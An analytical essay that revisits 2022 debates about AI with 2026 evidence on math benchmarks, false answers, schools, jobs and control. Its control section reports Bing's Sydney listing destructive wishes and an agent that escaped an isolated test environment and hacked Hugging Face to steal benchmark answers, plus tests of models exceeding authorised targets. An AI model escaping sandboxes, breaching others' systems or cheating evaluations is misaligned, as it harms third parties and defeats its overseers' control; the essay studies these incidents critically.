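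A system can be both unreliable and hard to control. A shop might train a customer-service chatbot to earn high satisfaction ratings. The chatbot misstates the refund policy because it has the facts wrong, and it has also learned to promise everyone a refund because that raises its ratings. The shop can correct the chatbot's facts or change its training goal, but either fix alone may leave the other problem in place.

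Marcus and Cotra could therefore both be right about their own subjects, and they disagree only about the future. Piper's program needs to be very competent. If Marcus was right that bigger networks wouldn't lead to general intelligence, such a program was further off than Cotra's forecasts implied.

### Who should decide, and whether to build it

Ovadya, Hard Fork's guest on 9 December, had proposed governing technology platforms democratically, which he called "platform democracy". The New York Times listed the proposal as further reading for the episode. It matters in practice who makes the decisions. For InstructGPT, the researchers and their contractors had decided which answers counted as good.

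Democratic governance would let the public set the rules for a chatbot, but it wouldn't make training any better at getting the chatbot to follow them. Roose's preferred remedy, pressure on the companies, leaves the decision with them. He also told Crooked Media about efforts to inform the government, such as a boot camp at Stanford where congressional staff learned what the latest systems could do.

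Beutler argued that narrow tools could bring many of the benefits "without opening the Pandora's box". Some benefits might not need AI. He asked, for example, why working towards a therapy bot was better than a political project to give people more human therapists. Roose's answer about the demands of therapy explains why a narrow bot would disappoint, but it doesn't address the option of more human therapists. Roose also conceded that weighing the risks of general AI against its usefulness came down to "subjective judgment calls".

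Narrow tools would reduce some dangers more than others. A transcription program can still get words wrong, but it can't argue with a million voters, and it has little ability to attack the world's computers. But if one company limited itself to narrow tools, others could still build broader ones, because the research had spread so freely.

Beutler also doubted that past inventions were a good guide. He said nobody would unmake penicillin, and people might accept nuclear fission's mix of good and bad, but the makers of AI couldn't promise that it wouldn't end the world. As a general test of technological progress, Roose asked whether you would switch lives with someone who lived 200 years ago, and said he wouldn't. Beutler replied that there had been backsliding, and that in 50 years people might still regret a world changed by AI. Roose's test adds up the effects of every technology since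 about 1820, so it can't show whether a particular one was worth having. It is also biased when the risk is extinction, because only people whose civilisation survived can answer.

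## Where the two sides differed and what later evidence shows

In 2022 Roose asked people to take seriously the possibility that AI would keep improving at the same pace or faster. Marcus doubted that bigger networks would become reliable, and had published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall." Roose turned out to be right, at least about hard mathematics. It is less clear that the systems became trustworthy, and high test scores don't show how the systems affected schools and offices or whether their makers can control them.

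### Progress on hard problems

FrontierMath is a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released it in November 2024 because the leading models' scores on older tests had become too similar. More than 60 mathematicians helped write it, and at first the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. Fields Medalist Terence Tao thought the hardest problems might stump AI for several years, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

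Epoch added a harder set, Tier 4, in July 2025. Most of its authors were professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each spent weeks on a piece of research and condensed it into a question whose answer a computer could check. Epoch wrote on its website that AI might not solve some of these problems for decades. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last of them after 14 months.

| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
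| --- | --- | --- |
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | Original | About 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Original | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Revised | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Revised | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), September 2026 | Revised | 97.6% |

Tier 4 now has 41 unpublished problems, so 97.6% is 40 of them. Models have solved every problem at least once, which is why Epoch considers the set saturated.

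Epoch AI revised FrontierMath in June 2026 to address errors in 42% of its problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. Even if all 19 had been impossible to get right, a perfect model would have scored 62% on the old version. The best model in July 2025 scored about 5%, so faulty questions explain little of the rise.

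Part of the gain may also come from letting models work for longer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* mentions that the number of tokens a model could use on each problem increased tenfold in November 2025. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it, but a model from its competitor Anthropic reached 90.2%.

None of this refutes Marcus's narrower claim that size alone wouldn't make networks reliable. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to work on reinforcement learning and alignment as well as initial training. But anyone who took "hitting a wall" to mean that AI was about to stop improving was wrong.

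Problems that no human has solved are a harder test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. Bloom had picked them from 652 for their interest and difficulty. The systems worked without human help, on a budget of $300 per problem, and had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four systems resolved none.

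Mathematicians hadn't resolved any of the 68, so a 3% success rate is better than it looks beside 97.6%. The budget for one system was $20,400, so Astra's two results cost at most $10,200 each with all the failures included, which is cheap for research mathematics.

This kind of test also measures how often AI fails, which announcements leave out. In a 2026 lecture, Tao complained that AI successes are announced and failures are not. In May, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions that Claude Fable 5 had found. These results are impressive and show that AI can sometimes do research of this kind, but they don't show how often it fails.

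Progress outside mathematics was less even. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an overall score of 166 on an Epoch index that combines many tests, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. In software engineering, Astra trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167. On another composite index, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Astra level with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points behind Fable 5.1. AI progress looks faster on Tier 4 alone than on these broader measures.

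By November 2026, a sceptic could accept that AI was improving. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology. They expect its effects on society to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by its abilities. They reject what they call technological determinism, the view that superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks, and attribute that view to many AI chief executives.

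The main question is whether more capable AI can remove the bottlenecks itself. Designing a drug faster doesn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for two years, but better predictions might reduce the number of failed trials, and software could shorten the paperwork. The view that bottlenecks will limit AI's effects is also hard to test, because slow adoption could be due to slow institutions or to products that aren't good enough yet.

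### False answers

More advanced models still made things up. In February 2023, Microsoft's search engine Bing had a new chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Roose considered the chatbot the most advanced conversational AI he had ever encountered. Derek Thompson, host of The Ringer's podcast *Plain English*, interviewed Roose that month and described a user who had asked the chatbot where the second *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot insisted that the year was 2022, and when the user corrected it, it told the user to apologise.

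That is one anecdote from a product's first weeks. But the high scores of 2026 don't establish that the problem has gone, because of how Epoch awards points. On FrontierMath, a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer earns zero, the same as no answer. If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns nothing, so guessing is always the better strategy. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would earn p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average, and would beat declining only when p was above one half. A model can therefore do very well on such a test without being able to distinguish the questions it will probably get wrong.

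Measuring how often a model gives a false answer instead of declining takes a different statistic from accuracy. For example, two hypothetical models might each answer 60 of 100 factual questions correctly. On the other 40, the first gives 30 false answers and declines 10 times, while the second gives 4 false answers and declines 36 times. They are equally accurate, but the first gives false answers to 75% of the questions it doesn't get right, and the second to 10%.

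A user would notice the share of all answers that are false, which these percentages don't measure. The first model gives 90 answers, of which 30 (33%) are false. The second gives 64, of which 4 (6%) are false. A model can have a high guessing rate and still seldom mislead anyone if it answers almost every question correctly.

Models can differ a great deal on this measure because the developer partly decides how cautious to make them. OpenAI said in 2022 that training ChatGPT to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could have answered correctly. A company selling a general assistant may accept more false answers to avoid irritating refusals, whereas a hospital would probably accept more refusals to avoid false answers.

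A correct answer can also rest on bad reasoning. When Tier 4 came out, AI had solved only three of its problems, and those solutions relied on true assumptions that the models hadn't properly justified. But Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

The revision of FrontierMath is evidence that AI can help catch mistakes, too. 量子位 reports that OpenAI noticed more errors in the problems than it had expected. Epoch then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems, and mathematicians reviewed each one. On Stack Overflow in 2022, chatbots had produced plausible answers faster than volunteers could check them. With FrontierMath, the models helped experts find mistakes that other experts had missed, and people still made the final decision.

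Lean takes this further, because a computer rejects a false proof with almost no effort from anyone. Marcus's complaint about reliability is therefore much weaker now where a machine can check the work. It still applies to a biography or legal advice, where a person has to check the facts.

### Schools and offices

Many educators had told Roose that ChatGPT would mean the end of homework. The Daily took up the subject in a 2023 episode, *Suspicion, Cheating and Bans*, for which Stella Tan, a producer, talked to teachers and students finishing their first semester with the chatbot. The Daily described "an anguished debate" over whether ChatGPT is a useful research tool or "an irresistible license to cheat". In December 2022, it had written of "extraordinary powers". The background reading included a New York Times technology columnist's argument that the educational potential outweighed the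 risks, a view Roose also expressed on WNYC.

Interviews are a good way to find out how a classroom has changed, but not whether pupils learned more. To test that, a researcher could randomly assign half the pupils to practise with a chatbot and half to practise without one, then give everyone the same exam with no chatbot. Suppose the chatbot group gets 90% of the practice questions right and the other group 70%, but in the exam the chatbot group scores 60% and the other group 65%. The pupils with the chatbot would have learned less, despite doing better in practice. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would conclude that the chatbot was a successful tutor, as Roose did after using ChatGPT to teach himself for a week.

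Roose had left open whether ChatGPT was the start of mass unemployment in office work or "just a nifty tool". The tools have since become much better at office tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6%, taking about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. If the score is the share of tasks completed, Astra needs about 55 minutes of running time per completed task and Sol about 114. Astra would still fail more than a quarter of the tasks, so an employer would still need somebody who can tell which ones failed.

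A company deciding whether to automate a job would consider the cost per task and the wages of whoever checks the result. Artificial Analysis found that Astra matched Claude Fable 5 on its index of coding agents, programs that carry out a programming job over many steps, at less than half the cost per task. OpenAI had raised the price per token to 2.5 times that of Sol, but Astra used only about a third as many tokens, so a task at its highest setting cost about the same as before.

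These figures measure tasks, and employment can change quite differently. Employment figures also need to distinguish the hiring of young people from the total number of jobs. If a firm with 100 employees normally replaces the ten who leave each year with ten graduates, but hires only five because of AI, its recruitment of young people halves while its total employment falls by just 5% in the first year. Reports of a collapse in entry-level hiring and of almost no change in total jobs could therefore both be true.

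A fall in hiring would not by itself show that AI was the cause, either. Firms also hire fewer graduates in a downturn, so researchers have to compare occupations in which AI can do much of the work with occupations in which it can't. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, total employment should change modestly at first, because firms take time to reorganise. The young might still feel the effects early, because cutting recruitment requires much less reorganisation than replacing existing staff.

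The political reaction came faster. WNYC's page for *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash*, an episode of The New Yorker Radio Hour from 20 November 2026, says that opposition to data centres became a key issue in that year's midterm elections and that people constantly discussed job loss. Roose had told Beutler that who gains from automation was a political question, but he had been thinking of wages and unions, and much of the fight in 2026 was over data centres.

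### Control

Cotra warned in 2022 that developers might fail to train AI systems to do what they want. Roose encountered an early example in Bing's chatbot. On the night of Valentine's Day 2023, he talked to it for about two hours, in a conversation of some 10,000 words. He had seen screenshots of its strange answers and wanted to test its limits. He brought up Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of a person that holds hidden desires, and asked the chatbot about its own.

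The chatbot, which gave its name as Sydney, answered with a list of destructive acts. Roose told The Ringer that it described wanting to steal nuclear secrets and release a deadly virus. For the last third of the conversation it kept telling him it loved him, until he gave up and ended the chat.

A language model continues the text it has, and Roose's text invited a dark monologue, so this is weak evidence that the chatbot had any such aims. The question about Jung doesn't explain the declarations of love as well. Microsoft's surprise matters most. Roose said the company clearly hadn't anticipated that people would use the product this way. Microsoft capped conversations at 11 responses, then at five, before starting to loosen the limit. The cap prevented long, wandering conversations, but it didn't change what the model would have written in them.

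By 2026 the systems could act as well as talk. In July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a cybersecurity benchmark, and had loosened the usual safeguards to measure their full capabilities. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how an agent running on these models escaped a test environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, to obtain the benchmark's hidden answers. The known damage was limited to several credentials and some internal datasets. Hugging Face had found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models, but was still checking whether the breach had affected customer data.

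Experts disagreed about whether the agent had "gone rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said it hadn't, because it did what it was asked to do and basically cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, without any malicious goal. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, reject the word, like Woodward, but add that the systems still pose risks.

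Hobbhahn's reading seems better to me than Woodward's.

As he pointed out, hacking another company was never an acceptable way to complete the test. A contractor who burgled a neighbour to finish a job on time couldn't excuse it by saying the client had asked for speed.

The incident resembles Piper's thought experiment about the program that wanted more computing power. In both, a system with a harmless goal takes something belonging to others because it would help achieve that goal. But the differences are large. The agent took data and hurt nobody, and OpenAI had switched off protections that customers' versions have. The incident therefore supports the first half of Piper's story, about where a badly specified goal can lead, but provides little evidence about the second half, in which people can't stop the program.

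Some of the failure was ordinary carelessness. Stephen Casper of Harvard's Kennedy School noted that OpenAI only afterwards described monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions, having previously checked each step separately. He thought such monitoring should be standard. A series of steps can be harmful even if each looks innocent, just as many small withdrawals can empty a bank account.

OpenAI then built a test, informed by the incident, of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. This is a big improvement on a failure that OpenAI knew about, but a model with no failures in a test may still fail occasionally. A model that failed 3% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of completing 100 independent runs without a failure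 (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). Even a model that failed only once in 10,000 tasks would go beyond its target about 100 times in a million such tasks. New kinds of task could also cause failures that nobody has thought to test for.

### Roose's change of view

In 2022, Roose told Beutler that the robot apocalypse worried him but didn't keep him up at night. In 2026 he returned to The Daily for an episode called *AI Is Outsmarting Its Creators*, whose description mentions his "dwindling sense of techno-optimism". The new title is close to an answer to the question in the 2022 episode's title, but it compares AI with the companies that build it rather than with society, which Roose had called unready.

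That autumn Roose was promoting *The AGI Chronicles*, his book about the race to create superintelligence. The headline of CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI*, from 1 October, quotes him saying "We are faced with very intelligent, charming sociopaths". The article introduces his book in the context of a "barrage of reports" about AI agents defying their makers.

The phrase shows how far the worry had moved since ChatGPT's first weeks. Klein and Marcus had described a system that was indifferent to the truth, whereas a sociopath is indifferent to other people, and a very intelligent one is dangerous because he is competent. The phrase goes too far as a description of the Hugging Face agent, because cheating would have raised the agent's score, which explains its behaviour without any appeal to character.

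Roose hadn't become a simple pessimist, though. *The Case for A.I. Optimism*, ponder's listing of David Remnick's interview with him in The New Yorker that November, includes "why not to freak out, too much" among the interview's subjects. He had combined hope and alarm in 2022 too, but the alarm then was mostly about what the next models might do. By 2026 he could point to things that models had done.
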